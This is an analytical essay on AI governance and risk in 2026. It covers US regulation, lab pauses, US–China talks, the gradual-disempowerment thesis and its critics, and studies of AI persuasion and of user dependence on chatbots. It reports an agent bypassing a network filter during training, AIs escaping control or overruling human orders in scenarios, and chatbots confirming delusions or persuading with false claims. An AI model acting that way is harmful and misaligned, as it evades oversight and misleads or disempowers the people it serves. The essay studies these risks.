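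According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now favours starting with regulation inside the United States and then inviting China to match it. That would avoid waiting for China to agree, but the plan would depend more on Congress. Writing in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* in June 2026, Hashim expected a federal AI bill to stall because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms and Republican leaders were also sceptical. The Democrats won in November, which removed one of those obstacles, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

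A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the government wouldn't take over the AI companies. Presidential candidates would compete to offer dramatic solutions, and a takeover is simpler to explain than an inspection regime. The reader also doubts that a government could make a slowdown deal with China while leaving superintelligence in private hands. But even if shareholders kept the companies, Plan A would already amount to much of a soft nationalization, because the state would decide where every advanced chip goes and how capable a model may be.

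### The companies slow down first

Some people at the AI companies also began calling for a slower pace in 2026. Employees published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July, the same month as Plan A. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

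On 12 September Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2024 he had treated society mainly as a limit on how fast AI could change the world, but now he wanted AI companies to limit themselves. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. That month the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed only to the evaluators and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but they could make a later slowdown easier to verify.

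Both companies had already paused some of their work. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Besides its two-week pause in August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, six days after lifting that hold. In late September, after an agent bypassed a network filter during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported.

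These pauses show that a company can slow down much faster than a legislature can force it to, because a chief executive can stop a training run without winning a vote. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and its competitors didn't have to follow. A company that paused for longer would lose its position unless its rivals stopped too, and companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might face an antitrust case. They need a government to organize the slowdown, and Trump refused. He said the day after his September summit with Xi Jinping that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

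### Talks between Washington and Beijing

That summit still produced a small part of what Plan A would need. On 25 September, the White House announced the incident channel and a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. But Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

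Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He said in November that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

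Even the incident channel requires domestic rules that are not all in place yet. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. The Super Intelligence Force has told American labs to report rogue behaviour, but Congress has not passed a general reporting requirement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

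Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). After the two presidents met on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

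The military agreement goes further than one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has announced inspections to enforce it or a limit on how capable AI may become. The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the end of Plan A, when an AI can overrule a president who orders a nuclear launch. A rule requiring both a human order and the AI's consent could satisfy both, but Bessent has spoken of keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

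On chips, the two countries are moving away from the plan. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American labs had to keep their lead, and that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. Plan A needs both governments to know where almost every chip is. As China makes more of its own chips, American inspectors will be able to learn less from Nvidia's sales records.

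## Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if every government kept its promises and no AI system ever tried to seize power. Plan A's inspectors could count a country's chips and assess its AI systems' capabilities, but they couldn't tell whether people still make the decisions in the companies and ministries that use those systems.

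Jan Kulveit and colleagues published "Gradual Disempowerment" in January 2025, and it appeared later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation that all three depend on. The researchers think the loss could become permanent, and that people might eventually struggle to secure even food and shelter.

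Others had already described slow failures. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AI would make society very good at pursuing whatever it can measure. For example, a police force might get better at lowering the number of reported crimes without preventing more crime. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes a scenario of accumulating risk proposed by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights make each other worse until society collapses. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that doesn't require a collapse, in which the economy and the state may work better than ever while doing less and less for people.

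### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that today's institutions mostly produce what people want, although they often fail and there is no guarantee that they will keep serving people. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, buying, protesting or resigning, but also just by being necessary. An employer needs workers who can read the instructions and are well enough to turn up. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, most of whom must cooperate willingly. A television channel needs viewers. No large economy or state has ever been able to do without people, so it is easy to overlook how much their good treatment depends on their being needed.

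AI could end institutions' need for human workers and leave people formally free to vote and buy as before, but their votes and purchases would then have less influence. A strike works because the employer loses output, and a boycott works because the customers have money to withhold. An election relies on thousands of officials to carry out what the winners promised. If AI systems do the work, bring in the revenue and run the offices, people can express the same wishes but have much less power to enforce them.

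Institutions already reward some practices that are bad for people, such as making products that are hard to stop using. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees do, because some employees hesitate or complain.

Competition spreads the change to people who would rather avoid it. Suppose half the owners in an industry hand their decisions to AI and grow by 30 percent a year, while the other half insist on human approval and grow by 10 percent. After ten years, the first half has 84 percent of the business, even if none of the cautious owners have changed their minds.

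Gradual disempowerment is harder to resist than the race in *AI 2027*, where opponents of Agent-4 know which committee they have to persuade. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, opponents have no vote to win because the change comes from thousands of managers each making a small decision that looks sensible.

### An economy that can do without workers

Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, and most of those workers eventually found other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete for almost all mental work at once, including any new jobs that appear. A company can copy AI workers as soon as it has the computers to run them, whereas an accountant takes years to train.

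People who expect AI to replace human workers may act in ways that speed up the replacement. A student who expects AI to do accountancy by the time she graduates has little reason to study it, and a firm with the same expectation has little reason to train her. The supply of capable accountants then shrinks, which makes switching to AI look even more sensible.

At first the loss may be only relative. If human spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, people would be twice as rich, but their purchases would fall from, say, 60 percent of the economy to 12 percent. The rest might be trade between AI-run companies in chips, electricity and software. Later the loss could become absolute, if those companies outbid people for land, energy and materials. Humans in Hanson's scenario face a similar risk from ems.

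### Who makes culture, and what selects it

The most original part is about culture, which Kulveit and colleagues treat as something that evolves. People invent songs, prayers, recipes and political slogans, copy the ones they like with small changes, and forget the rest. Until now people have been the only carriers of culture, so no idea could last unless people kept learning it.

AI can take over every part of this process. It already writes songs and essays, chooses what people see online, and answers their questions about politics and love. AI companions can replace some of the friends and relatives from whom people learn their values. AI costs less than a human artist or tutor and is available at any hour, so people don't need to be forced to use it.

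Cultures have depended on people to sustain them, which has limited how harmful they can become. The Shakers, an American religious movement that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have almost none. A society whose beliefs made its people too sick or idle to work would lose out to its neighbours. Tom Davidson, who researches AI-enabled coups, criticizes much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* but calls this a great point. Once AI does the work, an economy can keep growing however badly its culture treats people, so competition no longer eliminates that culture.

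Cultural change could also become much faster. A preacher who revises his weekly sermon based on how the congregation responds gets 52 attempts a year, while an AI system that tests a new version of a message every hour gets 8,760 and can try thousands of versions at the same time. AI systems can pass ideas to each other without a person reading them. Scepticism, manners, laws and other defences against bad ideas improve only as fast as people notice what is going wrong.

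Davidson doubts that culture would turn against people this easily. He argues that as long as people have most of the money, they will decide what sells, even if AI produces all of it. He expects people who fall for addictive or manipulative content to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing. The paper's authors reply that culture largely determines what people want to buy. One of them points to anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have hardly any money but influence what some American billionaires believe.

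Davidson's mechanism is real, but it is slow. A generation may need ten or twenty years to see which of its habits turned out badly. That was fast enough when habits changed slowly, but it may not be if AI replaces them every few months.

### AI against champion debaters

Researchers can more easily test whether AI already changes people's minds better than other people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

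AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. Random members of the public managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. The debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight hours on paid preparation, and they could win £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI. They reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 points behind the AI.

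Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell how much of what they were told was false. If this holds outside the experiment, competition between persuaders will favour whoever produces the most claims, whether or not they are true.

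In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects mostly faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change a culture. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might hear the same view again before the effect of the last conversation fades, but the experiments didn't test this.

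The participants also had an unusual reason to keep reading, since the researchers were paying them. The researchers told the AI which side to argue, so their results are better evidence that AI gives power to whoever instructs it than that AI will shift culture in a direction nobody chose. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that AI companies could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

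### What people hand over to chatbots

People can lose control of their opinions by asking AI to form them, as well as by being persuaded. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations and identify those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or leave important personal decisions to the AI.

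Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made things up, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

Some users asked Claude to write every message to someone they were dating and to specify how many hours to wait before sending it. A few later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

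The most important result for the argument about culture is that users gave a thumbs-up to the moderate and severe cases more often than to the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that developers use to score answers during training. Its makers had trained it to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. A company that trains its AI on ratings like these could make the problem worse without intending to. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why.

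These numbers measure risk much better than harm. Clear signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief or regretted an action appeared in only a few conversations per 10,000, but that count may be too low because people don't always come back to tell a chatbot that its advice was bad. The study also concerns people's control over their own lives. People can give up some of that control, for example by letting Claude write their love letters, without losing any influence over the state.

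Sharma and colleagues expect that before AI competes with people directly, people who work with AI will outcompete people who don't. If those who rely on AI most put less of their own values into what they produce, the economy and culture will increasingly reflect values that nobody holds. This is plausible, but their data can't confirm it, because software had the lowest rates of disempowerment and accounted for about 40 percent of use.

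### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce all three needs. AI companies would pay the taxes, AI systems would draft and apply the laws, and an automated security force would obey orders that human soldiers might refuse.

The table gives an invented example of how a change in government revenue could shift power without any change in the constitution. It compares a country before and after AI takes over most paid work, with total revenue at the start set to 100. If all workers strike for a month, the government loses a twelfth of what it collects from them in a year.

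| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages and workers' spending | 80 | 20 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 5 | 115 |
| Other revenue | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 150 |
| Loss if all workers strike for a month | 6.7 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Loss if AI companies move a third of their business abroad | 1.7 percent | 26 percent |

The government is now 50% richer and could pay everyone a generous income, and everyone still has a vote. But a finance minister who used to worry about strikes now worries mainly about offending a few companies. Spending on people also brings in less tax revenue. If one unit spent on schools used to bring back 1.2 units in later taxes on wages, it now brings back 0.3. Voters may still insist on good schools, but the government no longer has a financial reason to fund them.

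Kulveit and colleagues compare gradual disempowerment to what happens in rentier states, which live mostly on income from oil or other resources and can therefore ignore their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway already had a strong parliament and honest courts when it found oil in 1969, and it has kept them. Apparently a country can keep good institutions if it has them before the money arrives. But Norwegians still staff their own ministries, police and army, and AI might replace them in those jobs too.

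Governments already use software in decisions about individuals. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to help select childcare benefit claims for investigation, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, which shows that parliament, journalists and the parents could still hold it to account. But by then many families had been in debt for years. Sharma and colleagues mention signs that members of the British House of Commons also use AI, to help write their speeches. This use affects what politicians say more than what the state does.

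### How a loss in one place spreads

People might hope to use one institution to correct another. If they lose their income, they can vote for a government that taxes AI companies. If the government ignores them, they can protest or support a newspaper that embarrasses it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these remedies could fail together. Suppose an AI company becomes a country's largest taxpayer and uses its position to win looser rules for AI companions. More people then spend their evenings with the company's companions. When a party proposes to raise the company's taxes, it faces voters who are fond of these companions and hear most of their news from them. The proposal fails, and the company has more to spend the following year.

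The links could also work in people's favour. Citizens who are rich and politically active can demand better media, and good media can help them keep their wealth. But these links may not preserve people's position, even though they start out with most of the money and all of the votes, because AI reduces the need for people in all three areas at about the same time. A government is a weaker check on companies if it has just begun to depend on them, and voters have less influence if they've just lost their jobs.

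### Would everyone lose power?

Davidson's main criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues don't show how all of humanity could lose power. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition could push their pay as low as that of ems, and governments could tax anything above that. He therefore expects wealth to become extremely concentrated, but still owned by people.

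Davidson has the same doubt about politics. A few dozen people lead the United States, China and the main AI companies. If their AI systems are honest, those systems will warn the leaders that they are about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to make a deal. He guesses that an outcome in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what people ask, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

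The paper answers that ownership and office are worth less than they seem. Property is safe only while a state protects it, and somebody who can no longer earn wages has nothing to fall back on if that protection fails. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Presidents and chief executives could end up in a similar position if AI systems serve the institution rather than the person who formally leads it. Leaders may also find it hard to agree on how to share the gains from cooperating, or they may accept a hundred years of wealth in return for letting AI take over afterwards.

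The example of the king supports the argument for gradual disempowerment less than it seems to. English kings lost their power to organized opponents who wanted it for themselves, not by quietly delegating it. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II fled the country when a Dutch army invaded. Later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. The example therefore fits a violent AI takeover at least as well as a gradual one.

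Davidson seems right that the case for everyone losing power is weaker than the case for most people losing it. The distinction would matter little to most people, who would have no more influence over a small group of owners than over a machine. But it affects what to do, because a few powerful people could still change course and others would know whom to pressure.

Some people also question whether losing power would be bad. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that the aristocracy declined because of the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost their position to other people, and their descendants could take jobs and vote like everyone else. Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.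 But people who had handed everything to AI would have to be right about its values the first time, because they would have few ways to correct it later.

### Where is the resistance?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. He says the feedback in their scenario always makes matters worse. Job losses weaken voters, weaker voters get worse laws, and worse laws lead to more job losses. He finds nothing in the scenario that counteracts this, such as voters who are angry about losing their jobs and get a law passed in response.

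He expects organized resistance, as in earlier periods of disruptive change. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent examples include hunger strikes, attempts to poison AI training data, and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organize. He imagines societies splitting into "AI-loyalists", who depend on AI for income or affection, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it. Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent a revolution.

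Jedlička also objects that the scenario assumes AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has strict rules on AI and strong protection for workers, and China's Communist Party can restrict whatever it considers dangerous. He therefore thinks "global and permanent" disempowerment is less likely than a world in which countries follow different paths.

Events in 2026 support Jedlička's point about resistance. American voters and California's governor were already pushing back while people still did most of the work, which is the kind of corrective feedback he finds missing from the scenario.

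Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging. The Luddites lost, after the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and he accepts that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters did better in 2023 because the studios couldn't make films without them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, resistance has the best chance while employers and governments still need the people who resist. People could be much angrier once most jobs have gone, but by then their resistance could achieve much less.

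Differences between countries may not last either. A region that keeps people in charge could fall behind economically, like the cautious owners in the earlier example. It could still govern itself well if faster-growing countries left it alone. That seems a reasonable hope for a bloc as large as the EU, but less so for a small country that imports its AI, chips and weapons.

Jedlička doesn't rule the scenario out. He thinks events could follow it for a long time until unrest suddenly breaks out, and that the mere expectation of advanced AI might be enough to cause that unrest.

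### How fast is gradual?

"Gradual" describes a loss of power in many small steps, without a coup or a decisive battle. It implies little about how long the steps take. If half of people's remaining decisions passed to AI every year, people would be making about 3 percent of the original total after five years. If half passed every decade, reaching that point would take fifty years.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, puts "gradual" in quotation marks. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. He says this holds even if AI does what its users and developers want, and he doubts that humans would survive disempowerment for long. Jedlička says the social reactions he describes may take years or decades, while the handover in the race ending of *AI 2027* takes only months.

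Davidson's most practical argument is that people can leave much of this problem for later, because a gradual danger gives them time to see it coming, and millions of AI systems could help them fix it. This is persuasive if the process takes fifty years, but much less so if it takes five. Even 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, which considers the problem potentially very important, says it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

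The problem could be hard to notice even if it started slowly. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, senators and regulators knew the date, the victim and the company responsible. But nobody opens an inquiry when an official stops checking an AI's recommendations because they are nearly always right. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how much influence people still have in each area, so that they can detect a decline before it is complete.

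In this scenario, institutions can change as fast as AI because nobody has to pass a law. A benefits office can hand its case reviews to an AI system within one budget year without changing its minister, statute or name. Taking the work back would be much slower, since the office would first have to find people who still knew how to do it.

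## Upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI

Jedlička argues that the sharpest break in society may come from people reacting to AI systems that nobody has built yet. In his August 2026 paper, he separates two events that most writers treat as one. The technological singularity is the arrival of AGI or an intelligence explosion. The social singularity is a break in social development caused by people expecting the technological singularity, and it could come first.

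Jedlička counts people's responses as a social singularity only if they become strong enough, and change institutions enough, to redirect the development, use or governance of AI itself. "Backlash, protest, or regulatory delay" alone does not qualify. Frightened voters might stop AI before it reaches the threshold, while governments that believe AGI is close might invest heavily in it and bring it sooner. He also allows that people might ignore the warnings, or that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power and delay change for decades.

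The officials in Aschenbrenner's scenario also act on a belief about the future. Jedlička extends the idea to investors, workers, parents and voters, who can't classify research or sign defence contracts, but there are many more of them.

### How a belief becomes true

Jedlička explains the mechanism with a bank run. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $10 million in cash and $95 million in sound loans. It can pay everyone, given time. Then a false rumour spreads that the bank is failing, and depositors demand half of their money. The bank hands over its cash and must quickly raise another $40 million. Buyers offer only 80 cents on the dollar, so it sells loans worth $50 million. It still owes $50 million but has only $45 million in loans left, so the rumour has made it insolvent.

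Even a depositor who knows that a rumour about her bank is false has a reason to withdraw her money if she thinks other people believe it. Investors and politicians are often in a similar position, because they have to guess what other investors and voters will do.

Jedlička points out that fear of AI could prevent the feared event, unlike a bank run, which brings it about. Something similar happened before 1 January 2000, when many people expected computers to misread the new date. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented serious failures or the danger was exaggerated. They would probably have the same argument about AI if fear of superintelligence led to strict limits and superintelligence never came.

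Predictions can also give people something to organize around. Jedlička's example is Marx, who forecast a conflict between workers and capitalists. Socialist movements adopted his theory and tried to bring the conflict about, and their opponents organized against them. The prediction also encouraged reforms that made revolution less likely. Bismarck, for example, introduced health insurance for German workers in 1883 partly to draw them away from the socialists.

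Jedlička doesn't give a date for the social singularity, and cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, among others, on why such events are hard to foresee. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprovoked, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, the riot ends with a single rioter. The two crowds would look almost identical in an opinion poll. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that no upheaval is coming, but this also makes the theory hard to refute, because any amount of calm is compatible with it.

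### Loyalists, radicals and robots

Jedlička's "AI-loyalists" would include the owners and employees of AI companies, and people at service and infrastructure firms whose jobs depend on AI's continued growth. They would have plenty of money to defend that growth. Governments might limit the number of opposing radicals by sharing the gains from AI or protecting some jobs. He adds that when a company lays people off, whether the public blames AI matters more than whether AI was the cause.

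Affection could bring in people with no financial interest. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak. When their mothers left, the children turned to the robots for comfort and security. Jedlička expects talking robots to seem even more like members of the family. Some adults are already attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, enough users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

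The opposing mechanism is reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat. A teenager whose AI tutor monitors and corrects him all day may come to hate it. But someone who loves an AI companion may feel the same urge when a legislator proposes to restrict it, so reactance could increase both opposition to AI and support for it.

These are believable causes of conflict, but most of them involve AI that people already live with. The Luddites were also reacting to something already happening, since their wages were under threat. Jedlička calls his historical analogies heuristic, and they are better evidence that people resist harm than that they revolt in advance. Cases in which people acted before the harm arrived would support his theory better.

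### A fictional memo and a fall in share prices

Stock markets are a good place to look for this upheaval, because share prices depend on what investors expect. Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, widely known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo to investors from June 2028, but describes itself as "a scenario, not a prediction".

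In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026. Companies lay off office workers and spend some of the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. A typical firm cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall by 14 percent, so it has no reason to stop when sales are weak. Many of the people who lose their jobs are high earners, and the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. Software companies default on their loans, and banks begin to worry about mortgages.

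Expectations about AI increase job losses in two ways. People who still have jobs save more because they fear losing them, and the drop in spending puts others out of work. And when a company's shares have fallen by 40 to 60 percent, its board demands action, so managers replace staff with AI sooner. Politics doesn't keep pace with these changes, and Congress is still arguing about payments to displaced workers when protesters blockade the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

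On Monday 23 February 2026, shares in many of the companies named in the memo fell. The delivery company DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone each lost at least 6 percent, according to Vlastelica and Ford in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*. The S&P 500 lost 1 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

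The memo was only part of the cause. President Trump had just raised tariffs, which Newser's *Dow Drops 822 Points After Trump Ramps Up New Tariffs* (2026) listed first among the causes. IBM lost 13 percent, its worst day since 2000, but Anthropic had announced that day that its coding tool could help modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 had already had a larger fall, of 1.6 percent, in an AI scare on 12 February. The memo probably mattered mainly because it turned an existing fear into a detailed story that named who would be hurt.

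Even so, expected harm from AI explains the fall in these shares much better than present harm does. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes a rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier. Investors also sold selectively. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of price movements around 24 February, finds the sharpest falls among companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly.

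Citadel also argued that the spiral would stop by itself. If every company tried to replace its office workers at once, computing would become more expensive until some of the workers were cheaper than AI again. The owners of AI would also spend or invest their profits, which would return the money to the economy. Some commentators replied that workers could still do badly for a long time, as they did in Britain during early industrialization, when output per person grew but wages stagnated.

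*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a similar crisis, finds that large and fast redistribution could prevent it entirely, and offers a way to settle part of this dispute. Evidence against the crisis by 2028 would include normal wage growth in the jobs most exposed to AI, new kinds of work appearing as fast as in earlier waves of automation, falling prices that leave the median household better off, and no rise in defaults in the most exposed sectors.

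On Tuesday the S&P 500 regained nearly three-quarters of Monday's loss after the chipmaker AMD announced a deal with Meta, according to CommBank's *US stocks rise after getting a reminder of AI's potential upsides* (2026). In July IBM issued a profit warning, which Fortune (2026) reported as apparent confirmation that AI was displacing traditional software. If so, investors foresaw real harm about five months early. The February sell-off then looks more like a forecast than a self-fulfilling panic, because nothing suggests that the fall in IBM's shares caused its later trouble. The scare also did not lead to a new law or change how anyone developed AI.

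### Why Americans oppose data centres

The campaign against data centres has lasted longer and changed local rules. More than 500 American jurisdictions had approved bans or temporary halts before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). On election day, voters passed 40 of 41 local measures. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that about half of these were in Ohio and some were only zoning or approval rules.

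In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65 percent opposed building data centres in their communities, as did 52 percent of Republicans. The researchers report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* that when people explained their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent the quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, which is not the same as expecting AGI.

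Some of this opposition comes from costs people already pay. In November 2025, two Republicans lost their seats on Georgia's utility commission after the main power company's bills had risen six times in two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Data centres are only "one of 20 things" pushing up bills, says Rob Gramlich, an electricity grid consultant, in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). But people blame data centres anyway, and Jedlička expects them to react to layoffs in the same way.

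Other opponents are reacting to expected harms that are much more ordinary than those of superintelligence. In Utah, residents feared that a planned AI campus of up to 9 gigawatts would use up scarce water. Stuart Adams, the state senate president who had championed the project, lost his party's primary in June by 43 percent to 34.

Attitudes to AI probably matter more than the August answers suggest, because people explaining why they oppose a data centre naturally talk about the building. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose having data centres nearby. The opposition goes beyond the usual dislike of large buildings, since a December 2025 poll found that Americans would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than near a data centre. But local costs, current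 or expected, still explain it better than any belief about AGI.

### What the election changed

AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56 percent of voters in the NBC exit poll, but they ranked last of five issues. The figure was 89 percent for the cost of living and 90 percent for government corruption. CBS News (2026) interpreted the election mainly as a verdict on Trump and the economy. AI may have decided some close races, but it does not explain the national result well.

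Politicians reacted before anyone had voted. A Republican campaign memo called data centres "the anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, an Ohio senator, and warned that other politicians would avoid data centres if he lost, which he did. In 2025, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that an advocacy group found Texas was still issuing some permits, and that the state then shut down its automatic system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a real moratorium.

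Abbott's reversal is more like a bank run than the fall in share prices is. Expecting voters to punish him for supporting data centres was reason enough to reverse, whether or not he believed the centres were harmful. But expecting to lose an election is different from expecting AGI, and politicians behave this way over many local controversies.

Expectations about AI itself have had a clearer effect on the companies that want to build data centres. Large projects in Texas have requested about 200 gigawatts of power, more than twice the grid's record peak of 85.5 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, but developers wouldn't request so much power unless they expected demand for AI to grow enormously. So far, beliefs about future AI have probably done more to get data centres built than to stop them.

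### What would count as a social singularity

Investment on this scale complicates Jedlička's definition of a social singularity, because he says people can change AI's course by accelerating it as well as by holding it back. The data-centre boom might therefore already qualify, but so might the British railway mania of the 1840s, when investors put large sums into lines that often lost money. Jedlička doesn't say how powerful a response has to be, and he accepts that other researchers still need to work out when each mechanism becomes decisive.

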